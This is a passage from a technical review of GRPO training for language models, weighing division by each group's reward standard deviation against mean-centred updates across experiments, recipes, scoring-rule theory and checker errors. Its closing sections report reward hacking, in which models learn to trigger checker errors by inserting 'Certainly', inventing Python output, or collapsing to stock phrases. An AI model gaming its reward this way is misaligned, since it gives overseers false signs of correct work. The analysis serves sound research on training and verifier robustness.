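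The Adam optimiser removes some of this difference because it cancels any constant factor in the gradient, but it only partly cancels a factor that changes during training. With the common decay rate of 0.999, its running average of squared gradients covers about 1,000 steps, more than many complete runs take. As the model solves more questions, its gradients shrink, and they shrink faster without division by the standard deviation. In the logistic model, going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95 reduces the mean-centred update to 19% of its former size and GRPO's update, with groups of eight, to 25%. Adam still divides by an average that includes the larger early gradients, so the run without standard-deviation normalisation slows down more.

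Adam also acts on the total gradient. If the loss contains an entropy bonus or a drift penalty, removing the division makes that term two to three times as strong relative to the reward, and changing the learning rate cannot undo this.

Experimenters can control for step length by tuning the learning rate separately for each rule. They can also add a rule that divides by a single standard deviation computed over the whole batch, which enlarges the steps without changing the relative weights of the questions. Among the comparisons below, only the small-model runs in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* use both controls.

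### Small models on school mathematics

Those runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three seeds for 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and groups of eight responses. The training questions came from GSM8K, which had been split into 4,695 easy and 1,909 hard questions according to how well another model did on them. All three rules subtracted the group mean and differed only in the divisor. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

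| Test | σ of each question | σ of the batch | No division |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 97.2 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| GSM8K, hard | 87.1 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| MATH, level 2 | 58.3 | 55.7 | 54.1 |

Dividing by each question's own σ gives the best result in every row, 2.1 to 4.2 points above no division. The difficulty weights explain only part of this lead, because dividing by one number for the whole batch gains 1.0 to 1.6 points without changing the relative weights. Using a separate divisor for each question adds another 1.1 to 2.6 points. On the hard questions it adds 1.8 points, but the standard deviations across seeds are 1.2 and 1.3, so three seeds are not quite enough to rule out chance there. The evidence is stronger on MATH.

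The learning rate is unlikely to explain the result. The experimenters tried five rates for each rule, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and presented results for all three rules at the rate that worked best for the rule that does not divide by the standard deviation. They report that the results were similar when each rule used its own best rate.

For the first 100 steps, the three rules did equally well. On the hard questions, dividing by each question's σ was about seven points ahead of no division by step 300 and about three points ahead by step 500. A difference in learning speed would be expected to produce a gap that opens and then narrows. According to the paper, the lead started late because the questions that produced a gradient early on had similar divisors. The paper's condition for a better guarantee already held during the first 100 steps, so the condition is not enough to predict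 a visible gain.

A shorter experiment found no benefit from dividing by σ. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on GSM8K for 80 steps, with 32 questions per step, eight answers per question and two seeds. One variant replaced GRPO's division by answer length with division by a constant. Dr. GRPO made the same change and also dropped the division by σ, so comparing the two isolates the effect of dividing by σ.

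Dr. GRPO scored 52.9% and 54.4% on its two seeds, against 52.6% for standard GRPO on one seed. The averages for the four variants ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and Dr. GRPO's was the highest. Removing the division by σ therefore did not lower the average score here, and raised it by at most four points. Two seeds of the same variant differed by up to 1.8 points, and Hou concludes that the choice of variant matters little at this scale. All the variants used the same learning rate, which Hou had chosen with the division in place, so if the choice favoured either rule, it probably favoured standard GRPO.

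The two experiments' results may differ only because Hou stopped training before a difference could appear. Hou's 80 steps drew 2,560 questions, less than half of one pass through the training set. In the runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rules still performed equally well after 6,400 draws.

Both experiments also used groups of eight answers per question, which keep GRPO's objective close to the plain success probability. Groups of 128 bring it much nearer to the arcsine. In Tajwar and colleagues' long runs on GSM8K with groups of that size, GRPO finished 1.8 points ahead of RLOO at pass@1. That lead is no larger than the leads with groups of eight, even though the difficulty weights differ far more. But the model was also much smaller, so the comparison cannot show how the benefit depends on group size.

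### A larger model, and a method that undoes the reweighting

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* also reports two sets of runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, again with groups of eight but only 16 questions per step. One set trained on the harder levels of MATH, with a single seed for each rule. After 400 steps, on a test drawn from the American Mathematics Competitions, dividing by each question's σ scored about two points higher than dividing by the batch's σ and about six points higher than not dividing. The test is small and scores varied a lot between checkpoints, but the order of the three rules held over the last 150 steps.

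The other set of runs trained on 256 MATH problems of all levels, 68% of which the model could solve from the start. Across three seeds, average accuracy on those same problems late in training was 85.9% when dividing by each question's σ, 85.4% when dividing by the batch's σ and 86.1% with no division. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.6 points, so these results don't show that any of the three is better.

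The paper attributes the tie to the training set, in which most groups produced no gradient and the remaining questions were too similar for their standard deviations to differ much. This is plausible, but the two sets of runs also differed in their tests and number of seeds, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

The second set included a fourth rule, IS-GRPO, which did best with 87.1%. It keeps GRPO's division but samples each question with probability proportional to a running estimate of that question's σ. With large groups, this sampling cancels the division, so training again maximises the average success probability. The paper's convergence guarantee for this method does not require the questions to be perpendicular.

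With groups of eight, IS-GRPO more than cancels the division by σ. Group standard deviations are too low on average for very hard and very easy questions, which reduces both how often the trainer draws them and how much they count when drawn. If the running estimates settle at the average group standard deviation, a question at p = 0.05 gets only about a third of the weight of one at p = 0.5. The most successful rule in these runs therefore favoured questions of middling difficulty, whereas dividing by σ alone favours very hard and very easy ones. Its lead over the undivided rule was one point and probably came from avoiding groups that give no gradient. The lead was largest early on, at 3.5 points after 50 steps, by which time the trainer had tried every question once and could stop drawing those that produced such groups.

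### Agent tasks

Wang and colleagues report the largest gap in any of these comparisons, and it contradicts their noise argument. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on four tasks for up to 400 steps, with eight questions per step and groups of sixteen, and recorded each run's highest success rate.

| Task | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 70.9 | 23.2 |
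| MetaMathQA (mathematics with retries) | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Countdown (reaching a number by arithmetic) | 95.7 | 96.5 |

GRPO and Dr. GRPO performed almost the same on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, FrozenLake, GRPO reached three times the success rate of Dr. GRPO. FrozenLake is the only task in which chance affects the outcome, since 2% of moves do not go as intended. If dividing by the standard deviation mainly amplified noise, GRPO should have done worse there.

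The gap appeared again when Wang and colleagues repeated every run with a filter that drops the questions with the lowest reward variance. With the filter, GRPO reached 67.9% on FrozenLake and Dr. GRPO reached 23.8%. A vision-language model stalled at a similar level on this task without the filter, reaching 16.0% from text and 19.5% from images, but reached 69.5% and 79.0% with it. Runs on FrozenLake thus seem either to reach a high score or to stall at a low one, and a modest difference in early progress may determine which.

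The comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing by σ, because Dr. GRPO removes the division by length as well. All the runs also used the same learning rate and an entropy bonus of fixed size, and the bonus has a larger relative effect in Dr. GRPO because the reward gradient is smaller. Of these tasks, only FrozenLake has an essentially binary reward. The others give partial credit, so dividing by σ does not lead to the arcsine objective for them.

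### Studies that change several things at once

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, which introduced Dr. GRPO, is the most cited source for dropping the division by σ, but its main result concerns answer length. Under GRPO, wrong answers grew longer during training, and Dr. GRPO prevented this while maintaining accuracy. Dividing by σ multiplies every advantage in a group by the same number, so it cannot favour a long wrong answer over a short one to the same question. The shorter answers must therefore come mainly from Dr. GRPO's other change, which removes the division by length.

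The paper also reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.3% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or 13 problems out of 30. That score reflects the whole training setup, including the choice of training questions and prompt template, and such choices can matter far more than the divisor. Before training, the same model scored 50.6% on a set of 500 MATH problems with one template and 69.0% without a template. In Hou's experiment, adding three worked examples to the prompt raised the untrained model's score on GSM8K from 0.08% to 18.3%.

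Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) also subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, and say that this reduces the difficulty bias and works better in practice. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, they train models to state a confidence for each sentence that matches how consistently the models would give the same answer again.

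The study's reward is a weighted sum of scores for the faithfulness of the stated confidence, its agreement with the facts, the accuracy of the answer and its format, rather than a binary reward. For such a sum, dividing by σ generally gives an update that is not the gradient of any objective. Also, if eight answers receive nearly identical totals, σ is tiny, and dividing by it magnifies differences that may mean nothing, a problem that binary rewards do not have. The study is thus evidence against dividing graded rewards by σ, but provides little evidence about the binary case.

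### What training recipes do

Open training recipes divide by the group's σ, replace it with the σ of a larger batch, or leave it out.

| Recipe | Divisor | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | σ of each group | none specific to binary rewards |
| DAPO | σ of each group | none; the changes concern other parts of GRPO |
| Magistral | σ of each minibatch | avoids extra weight on easy and hard questions |
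| Dr. GRPO | none | removes the difficulty bias |
| Metacognitive feedback | none | reduces the difficulty bias; better results |

Training recipes that keep the division can achieve strong results, but this does not show that the division helps. *GRPO++*, Wolfe's overview of changes to GRPO, reports that Qwen2.5-32B scored 50% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination when trained with DAPO, compared with 30% with plain GRPO. DAPO still divides by σ, but it loosens the upper clipping limit, replaces groups whose answers all receive the same reward, weights all tokens equally and penalises overlong answers gradually.

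Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a small length penalty. DAPO subtracts up to 1 from the reward of an answer that comes close to the length limit or exceeds it. Suppose all eight answers in a group are right and one of them loses 0.1 for length. The division changes that answer's advantage from −0.0875 to −2.65, which is exactly what a single wrong answer among eight would get after the division. DAPO avoids this case by discarding groups in which every answer is correct. A recipe that kept such groups and combined a small length penalty with the division would penalise slightly long answers as if they were wrong.

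Other choices in a training recipe can make the division nearly irrelevant. Wolfe reports that Olmo 3, an openly documented model, was trained with eight answers per question after its developers removed questions that were too easy or too hard. If such a filter leaves only questions with p between 0.2 and 0.8, GRPO's weights with groups of eight differ by at most 14%. The filter has to be updated during training to keep the differences this small, because questions move out of the range as the model improves.

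With no clear winner, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) suggests starting with plain GRPO and switching to Dr. GRPO if answers grow longer without becoming more accurate, or if very easy questions seem to dominate the updates. Only the second symptom concerns division by σ. It is a sensible reason to drop the division, because GRPO gives nearly solved questions as much extra weight as nearly hopeless ones, and late in training there may be many more of the former. However, Verma's evidence for the switch is limited. When a model that answers questions by searching stopped improving, he introduced partial credit, Dr. GRPO's changes and DAPO's replacement of silent groups together. Results then improved somewhat, and he considers partial credit the most important of the three.

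## What gains probability when answers compete or the checker errs

Training can raise the average of p while the probability of a right answer to some questions falls almost to zero. Probabilities sum to 1, so one answer can gain only what others lose. When the checker errs, p is the probability of a rewarded answer, whether or not it is right. Dividing by σ affects both problems, but with groups of eight sampled answers, its effect is small compared with that of training to raise p at all.

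### Questions the model cannot tell apart

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, considers a class of questions that look alike to the model. The usual method gives answer A, which is right for 70% of them. The other 30% have a subtle condition that makes B right. The model has to treat them all the same way, giving A with probability x and B with probability 1−x. The average objective over the class is 0.7h(x) + 0.3h(1−x), and its slope is

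0.7w(x) − 0.3w(1−x).

For the success probability, w is 1 and the slope is 0.4 everywhere, so x rises to 1 and B's probability falls to 0. For the logarithm, the slope is 0.7/x − 0.3/(1−x), which is zero at x = 0.7, so the model ends up giving each answer as often as it is right. The arcsine has the same weight at x and 1−x, so its slope is 0.4w(x), which is always positive, and B's probability again falls to 0. The same is true for any weight with w(p) = w(1−p), including GRPO's exact weight for finite groups.

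Whether this is a loss depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. A model that always answers A is right 70% of the time on the first attempt, while a model that answers A and B in proportion 70/30 is right 58% of the time. With sixteen attempts, the first model still solves 70% of the questions and the second solves 99.9%.

With three or more answers, the arcsine sometimes hedges. Let b₁ be the share of questions on which the most common answer is right, and b₂, b₃ and so on the shares of the others. Start with everything on the first answer and move a small probability ε to the rest. Near p = 1 the arcsine falls like √ε, so the first answer loses 2b₁√ε. The others start from zero, where the arcsine rises just as steeply, and the best way of dividing ε among them gains 2√ε × √(b₂² + b₃² + …). Hedging therefore pays when

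√(b₂² + b₃² + …) > b₁.

If the inequality fails, putting all the probability on the first answer is globally optimal, not just locally. An answer that is right for more than half the class always gets all the probability, because the root of the summed squares cannot exceed the sum of the minority shares, which is less than half. Shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 meet the condition, since √0.18 is about 0.424, which exceeds 0.4.

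| Objective | Best answer rates for shares 0.7 / 0.3 | For shares 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| GRPO, G = 8 or 16 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| Arcsine | 1 / 0 | 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Logarithm | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.3 / 0.3 |

Hedging under the arcsine objective depends on its weight growing without limit as p approaches 0, but the weight is bounded when groups are small. For the 0.4/0.3/0.3 class, GRPO would favour hedging only with groups of at least several hundred answers.

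### Better first attempts, fewer questions covered

This example resembles a pattern in real training. *AGPO* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but left pass@k at large k below that of the untrained model. The trained model could no longer solve some questions that the original solved occasionally. The paper attributes this pattern to PPO and REINFORCE as well as GRPO. Since plain REINFORCE does not divide by a per-question σ, the division cannot be the whole cause.

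With many attempts per problem, GRPO can fall behind the untrained model on one benchmark and stay ahead on another. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) cites published results for Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems. GRPO's lead over the untrained model shrank from 14.9 percentage points at one attempt to 3.0 at 64, and at 256 attempts GRPO was 0.8 points behind. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, GRPO stayed ahead up to 256 attempts.

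Fan breaks the failures down further by comparing four measures of accuracy: single-attempt accuracy at a sampling temperature of 1.0, single-attempt accuracy at 0.6 (a lower temperature makes the model choose more likely words more often), the accuracy of a majority vote over sixteen answers, and pass@16. The gaps between successive measures, plus the share of questions still unsolved at pass@16, add up to the whole single-attempt error at temperature 1.0. Fan trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 150 steps, using 32 questions per step and groups of eight, and measured each part of the error on MATH-500.

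| Layer of error | What would remove it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from sampling at temperature 1.0 | Lower temperature | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| Right answer usually the most common, but not always given | Majority vote | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Right answer sampled, but outvoted by a wrong one | An answer key | 15.6% | 16.8% |
| No right answer in sixteen | New solutions | 16.4% | 16.4% |

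All of the net gain came from the first two layers. Accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.4% at temperature 1.0, but only from 51.5% to 55.7% at temperature 0.6. Lowering the original model's temperature to 0.6 would therefore have matched the trained model's accuracy at 1.0.

The evidence that training suppresses outvoted right answers is weaker. The third layer grew by 1.2 points, or six questions out of 500, and pass@16 did not change. On a harder set from the American Mathematics Competitions, pass@16 fell from 56.7% to 53.7%, and on GSM8K pass@4 fell from 89.4% to 86.8%. These falls are consistent with suppression, but they come from a short run of one small model, with no matching run without division by the standard deviation.

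### Proper scoring rules

Fan's explanation treats the model's answer rates as a forecast of which answer is right. A scoring rule gives a forecast a score once the outcome is known, and it is strictly proper if reporting the true probabilities is the only way to get the highest average score. The logarithm is proper, which is why it settled at 70/30. So is the Brier score. If q(a) is the probability the model gives to answer a, and a* is the right answer, the Brier score is

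2q(a*) − Σ q(a)².

In the 70/30 class, half its average has slope 0.4 − (2x−1), which is zero at x = 0.7. Rearranging the definition gives

p = ½ × Brier score + ½ Σ q(a)².

The last sum is the probability that two sampled answers agree. It does not depend on which answer is right, so it grows whenever the model concentrates on any one answer.

Fan proves that any increasing objective h(p) splits in this way into a strictly proper score and a part that ignores the right answer, and that the split is unique up to a constant. For a sampled answer with probability q and mark R, the reward divides as

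h′(q)R = h′(q)(R − q) + q h′(q).

When the model's answer rates match the true shares, the first term averages to zero for every answer, so only the second can change the rates. The second term rewards each answer according to its current rate. At 70/30, it is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B under the success probability, 1.53 and 0.65 under the arcsine, and 1 for both under the logarithm. An equal reward for every answer has no effect on the average update, so the logarithm leaves the rates unchanged on average. With three or more possible answers, it is the only objective of the form h(p) that does so.

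Fan concludes that GRPO sharpens more strongly than the mean-centred rule. At 70/30, the gap between the two answers is 2.2 times as large under the arcsine objective (0.87 against 0.4), but most of the difference comes from a larger step size, since the arcsine weight is already 2 at p = 0.5. With that factor of 2 removed, the push is only 9% stronger at 70/30 but 2.3 times as strong at 95/5. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore matters mainly once one answer already dominates.

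The split is an identity, and another reader could take it as support for rewarding p. If people ask each question once, the model should concentrate on A, and the part that ignores the right answer moves it there. Fan replies that a majority vote over calibrated 70/30 answers also picks A, so the model can keep B available without losing accuracy. That works for anyone willing to draw the extra samples. Keeping B also leaves the model with right answers to learn from if it later becomes able to tell the two kinds of question apart.

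Fan proposes Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO) to preserve rare answers. It subtracts from each answer's mark the share of the other answers in its group that agree with it. Suppose one of eight answers is right, five give the same wrong answer and two give different wrong answers of their own. The right answer gets 1, each of the five gets −4/7 and the two isolated ones get 0. Even if all eight answers are wrong, the group still produces an update when some answers are more common than others. After a correction for the baseline, the average update is the gradient of the Brier score. Fan does not divide by σ, because that would change the objective again. Near the end of training, the method gradually reintroduces the plain success probability to improve single attempts.

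So far Fan has tested PSPO only in simulation. The simulation had 4,000 questions, each with five possible answers, divided into twenty classes. The usual answer was right for 45% to 85% of the questions in a class. In one version, nothing distinguished the questions within a class. In another, the model could learn to tell them apart, but only a tenth as fast as it could learn to favour the usual answer. Every method ran for 2,000 steps with groups of eight. The PSPO results below are from before the success probability is reintroduced.

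| Method | Indistinguishable, pass@1 | Indistinguishable, pass@16 | Slow to distinguish, pass@1 | Slow to distinguish, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.4% | 64.5% | 76.9% | 86.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 64.4% | 64.5% | 76.8% | 86.0% |
| MaxRL | 60.5% | 71.8% | 75.9% | 96.1% |
| PSPO | 46.6% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 97.8% |

The simulated answers have no length, so GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ only in whether they divide by the standard deviation, and their results are nearly the same. In the slow version, among questions where right answers started out as a minority, the probability of a right answer fell below 1% on 21% of questions under GRPO and 25% under Dr. GRPO. The large differences are between these two rules and the other two. It is unclear how far those differences would carry over to a language model, since Fan chose the tenfold difference in learning speed.

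### The "No Free Lunch" theorem

Liu arrives at a similar trade-off without reference to scoring rules. In this model, the language model chooses among solution strategies, and training changes only how often it chooses each one. If it uses strategy j with probability w_j, and that strategy solves question x with probability q_xj, then

p(x) = Σ w_j q_xj.

The theorem's main assumption is that each strategy has some questions that only it can solve. The strategy probabilities w_j sum to 1, so any change to them lowers at least one, and the questions that only the corresponding strategy can solve become less likely to be solved. Every update that raises pass@1 therefore lowers p on some question.

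A strategy can lose probability even if it is the best one for some question. Liu gives an example with three strategies, each the best on a different one of three questions. The third strategy solves the first two questions 96% of the time, almost as often as the best strategies for them, while the first two strategies solve the third question only half the time. Moving probability from the first two strategies to the third, in the right proportions, raises p on two questions and lowers it on none.

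Training can make a model worse at some questions without pushing its pass@k below the original model's. To show that pass@k does fall below, Liu adds a second assumption, that only strategies with below-average overall success can solve the hardest questions. Training then takes probability away from all of those strategies, and at large enough k the original model overtakes the trained one. In Liu's simulations, this happened in all 400 cases that met the second assumption and in none of the 400 that did not.

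Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of questions a model can solve. The theorem supports this only for a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates. A model that learns to make fewer arithmetic slips when carrying out a strategy raises that strategy's success rate, q_xj, which the set-up rules out. Liu also does not show that real models have strategies as specialised as the assumption requires.

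### How much comes from the division

The first part of the theorem covers every update that raises pass@1, whatever its divisor, and it also covers the logarithm. A model that moves from 50/50 to 70/30 on the example class has also made B less likely. The objective determines where the movement stops, and for groups of eight that point is the same with or without the division.

The division does change the speed. If a single logistic parameter sets x for the whole 70/30 class, and the objectives are scaled to have equal weight at p = 0.5, as in the earlier speed calculation, training on the arcsine reduces B from 30% to 1% in about a third of the time that training on the success probability takes. GRPO with groups of eight takes about three quarters of that time. A short run with the division could therefore lose more of the rare answers than an equally short run without it, because training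 has progressed further.

When the model can tell questions apart, dividing by each question's standard deviation gives very hard questions extra weight, which should help pass@k. Liu's analysis leaves this effect out because its version of GRPO divides by one standard deviation pooled over all the questions. So the division has two opposing effects on coverage, and both are modest in small groups.

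Changing the advantages does not necessarily remove the pull towards the most common answer. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of coverage to reinforcing right answers too much. Their method adds a constant to the denominator, which limits the weight, and gives every wrong answer an extra −1. Since E[s] = 0, adding −1 to all wrong answers contributes ∇p to the average update. With many samples, the method's weight is therefore still the same at p and 1−p, and it would put all the probability on A. They report better pass@k on five mathematics benchmarks. If the method does protect rare answers, something other than this weight must be responsible, perhaps the updates it makes on groups with no right answer.

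### A checker that errs at random

Many checkers get some outcomes wrong, and even one that marks every outcome correctly may not reward what its designer wanted. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that a checker that checked only outcomes preferred the less faithful of two explanations 50.4% of the time, no better than chance.

The simplest errors are random. Let f be the probability that the checker accepts a wrong answer and m the probability that it rejects a right one. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, give the probability of a reward as

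u = f + (1−f−m)p,

with variance u(1−u). Write J for 1−f−m. With large groups the update is ∇u/√(u(1−u)), and ∇u is J∇p, so the weight on a gain in the true success probability is

J/√(u(1−u)).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression for the average difference in advantage between a right answer and a wrong one. Under the mean-centred rule, every question has weight J, so random errors only slow training. Dividing by the standard deviation means that the errors also change the questions' relative weights. As p approaches 0, u approaches f and the weight approaches the finite value J/√(f(1−f)). False acceptances therefore limit the weight on the hardest questions, and false rejections limit it on nearly solved ones.

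*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, quotes measured error rates for two checkers on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Treating these errors as random gives the following many-sample weights.

| Checker | f | m | Weight near p = 0 | At p = 0.5 | Near p = 1 |
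|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | no limit | 2 | no limit |
| 5% false acceptances | 0.05 | 0 | 4.36 | 1.90 | no limit |
| Rule-based program | 0 | 0.104 | no limit | 1.80 | 2.94 |
| Language model judge | 0.336 | 0.162 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.36 |

With the language model judge, the weights vary so little with p that the arcsine objective is close to the plain success probability. In groups of eight, small error rates matter less because the group size already caps the weight. At f = 0.05, the weight near p = 0 falls from 2.65 to 2.35, and its ratio to the weight at p = 0.5 falls from 1.43 to 1.33.

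The noise is a bigger problem on such questions. At p = 0.01 and f = 0.05, five out of six rewarded answers are wrong. The share of silent groups of eight falls from 92% to 61%, but most of the new mixed groups carry no information about which answers are right.

Rad and colleagues show that p rises towards 1, however slowly, if J is positive, falls if J is negative, and has no tendency either way if J is zero. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B to write Python, with artificial errors in the checker, and accuracy on new problems switched between rising and falling at J = 0, as predicted.

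El Mansouri and colleagues conclude, less favourably, that checker errors lower the final success probability. Their result differs because their analysis includes the drift penalty. Errors weaken the reward relative to this penalty, so training settles closer to the original model.

The kind of error also mattered in Rad and colleagues' runs. Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0% when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false acceptances, against 20.8% with a clean checker. The formula predicts this direction for a model that fails most questions. Near p = 0, the weight is 1 with a false-acceptance rate of f = 0.1 and a false-rejection rate of m = 0.6, but 0.61 with the two rates swapped. Without division by the standard deviation, the average updates would be equal. Extra noise from false acceptances could produce the same gap, but a matching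 mean-centred run would show whether the division is responsible.

Hou also tested checkers that make errors, using the 1-billion-parameter model and 80-step runs from the comparison of GRPO variants. Training with a correct checker raised accuracy on GSM8K from 18.3% to 44.4%. When the checker reversed 10% of its verdicts at random, two runs reached 42.1% and 45.9%, so little or nothing was lost. Reversing 30% preserved 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate validation set. The same error rates lowered accuracy far more when Hou used the checker to pick the best of 32 answers from the untrained model. Accuracy fell from 77.2% with a correct checker to 53.1% with 10% of verdicts reversed and 28.7% with 30%.

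Reversals at rate ε multiply the expected reward difference by 1−2ε. Dividing by σ does not cancel this reduction, because σ does not shrink by the same factor. Hou says the cancellation is exact and uses it to explain why training is robust. At p = 0.5, σ is 0.5 with or without reversals, so the update loses the full 20% at ε = 0.1. At p = 0.18, roughly where this model started, the many-sample update keeps only 72% of its size with the division, compared with 80% without it. A better explanation for the robustness is that Adam cancels much of any common reduction and that errors average out over many answers. Hou did not test a degraded checker without the division, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the division helped.

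A trainer who knows f and m can correct the marks by replacing R with (R−f)/J, which has the right average. But the corrected marks still take only two values, so standardising them gives the same advantages as standardising the uncorrected marks. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore apply their correction after the normalisation. With error rates estimated for real reward models, the correction improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

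All these formulas assume that a checker's errors on different answers are independent, which may not be true of real checkers. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on the eight answers in a group, though some of it may reflect the difficulty of the question. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that raising both error rates from 5% to 30% in a coding task reduced the best unit-test score only from 0.892 to 0.869, though each setting had a single seed.

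### Wrong answers that the checker reliably accepts

An error that depends on the answer is more dangerous, because the model can learn to trigger it. Suppose the checker accepts every answer that contains a certain word, and let e be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer containing it. The probability of a reward is then p + e, and training follows the gradient of 2·arcsin(√(p+e)). If only one answer in a group of eight is rewarded, it gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it is right or exploits the checker.

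Right answers and exploits then compete. If the right answer, the exploit and other wrong answers each have their own parameter in a softmax model, with u = p + e, the logarithm of p/e changes at the rate

h′(u) × (1−u) × (p − e).

Whichever side is more common gains probability relative to the other. Rad and colleagues prove a similar result for several kinds of right answer, where the kind that starts out most common ends up with all the probability. The divisor appears only in h′(u), so on a single question it changes how fast one side gains probability but not which side gains it.

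Dividing by the standard deviation can have a larger effect across questions. An exploit may work on every question, and on very hard ones it may be almost the only way to get a reward. With groups of eight, the division gives a rise in rewarded probability about 1.4 times as much weight on a question with u = 0.02 as on one with u = 0.5. With unlimited group size, the ratio is about 3.6. The division therefore gives more weight to the questions from which the model is most likely to learn the exploit.

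In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), whether correctness rose or fell depended on the share of accepted answers that were exploits at the start. When half were exploits, correctness fell throughout training while the acceptance rate rose. When a tenth were exploits, both rose throughout the run.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) built such errors into a checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with four answers per question. Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker accepted any answer that contained "Certainly", accuracy plateaued, at 64.3% according to Gupta and Joshi. The models added the word to mostly sound arithmetic, and soon nearly every answer earned a reward, which left few mixed groups to learn from.

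A checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced accuracy to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. The models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly, since this collapse could begin from a very low rate of false acceptances. The damage depended on how often the model initially produced the trigger for false acceptance and how much reward it gained from it. The models did not adopt a trigger that worked only half the time.

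Egashira and colleagues report similar results with Dr. GRPO. The comparison comes close to testing the division by the standard deviation, but with four answers per question, GRPO's weight varies by only about 7% between success rates near 0 or 1 and those near one half. Dr. GRPO also changes the length normalisation, which could matter when an exploit makes answers longer or shorter. A better test would use more answers per question and change only the division.

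Models also find exploits that nobody planted. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the judge was a language model that approved stock openings, and 94% of the answers became the phrase "Thought Process:". Five of the ten runs in another set collapsed, mostly to empty answers. The result was milder with Hou's format-only checker, where the model learned the format almost perfectly (97%) and gained between 16% and 30% of the accuracy that a correct checker produced.

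Gupta and Joshi remark that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts. The mean-centred rule does too, so removing the division by the standard deviation would not prevent this. Repairing the checker can help, but the number of errors removed is a poor measure of the benefit. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared repairs that removed the same number of errors and found that true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points.
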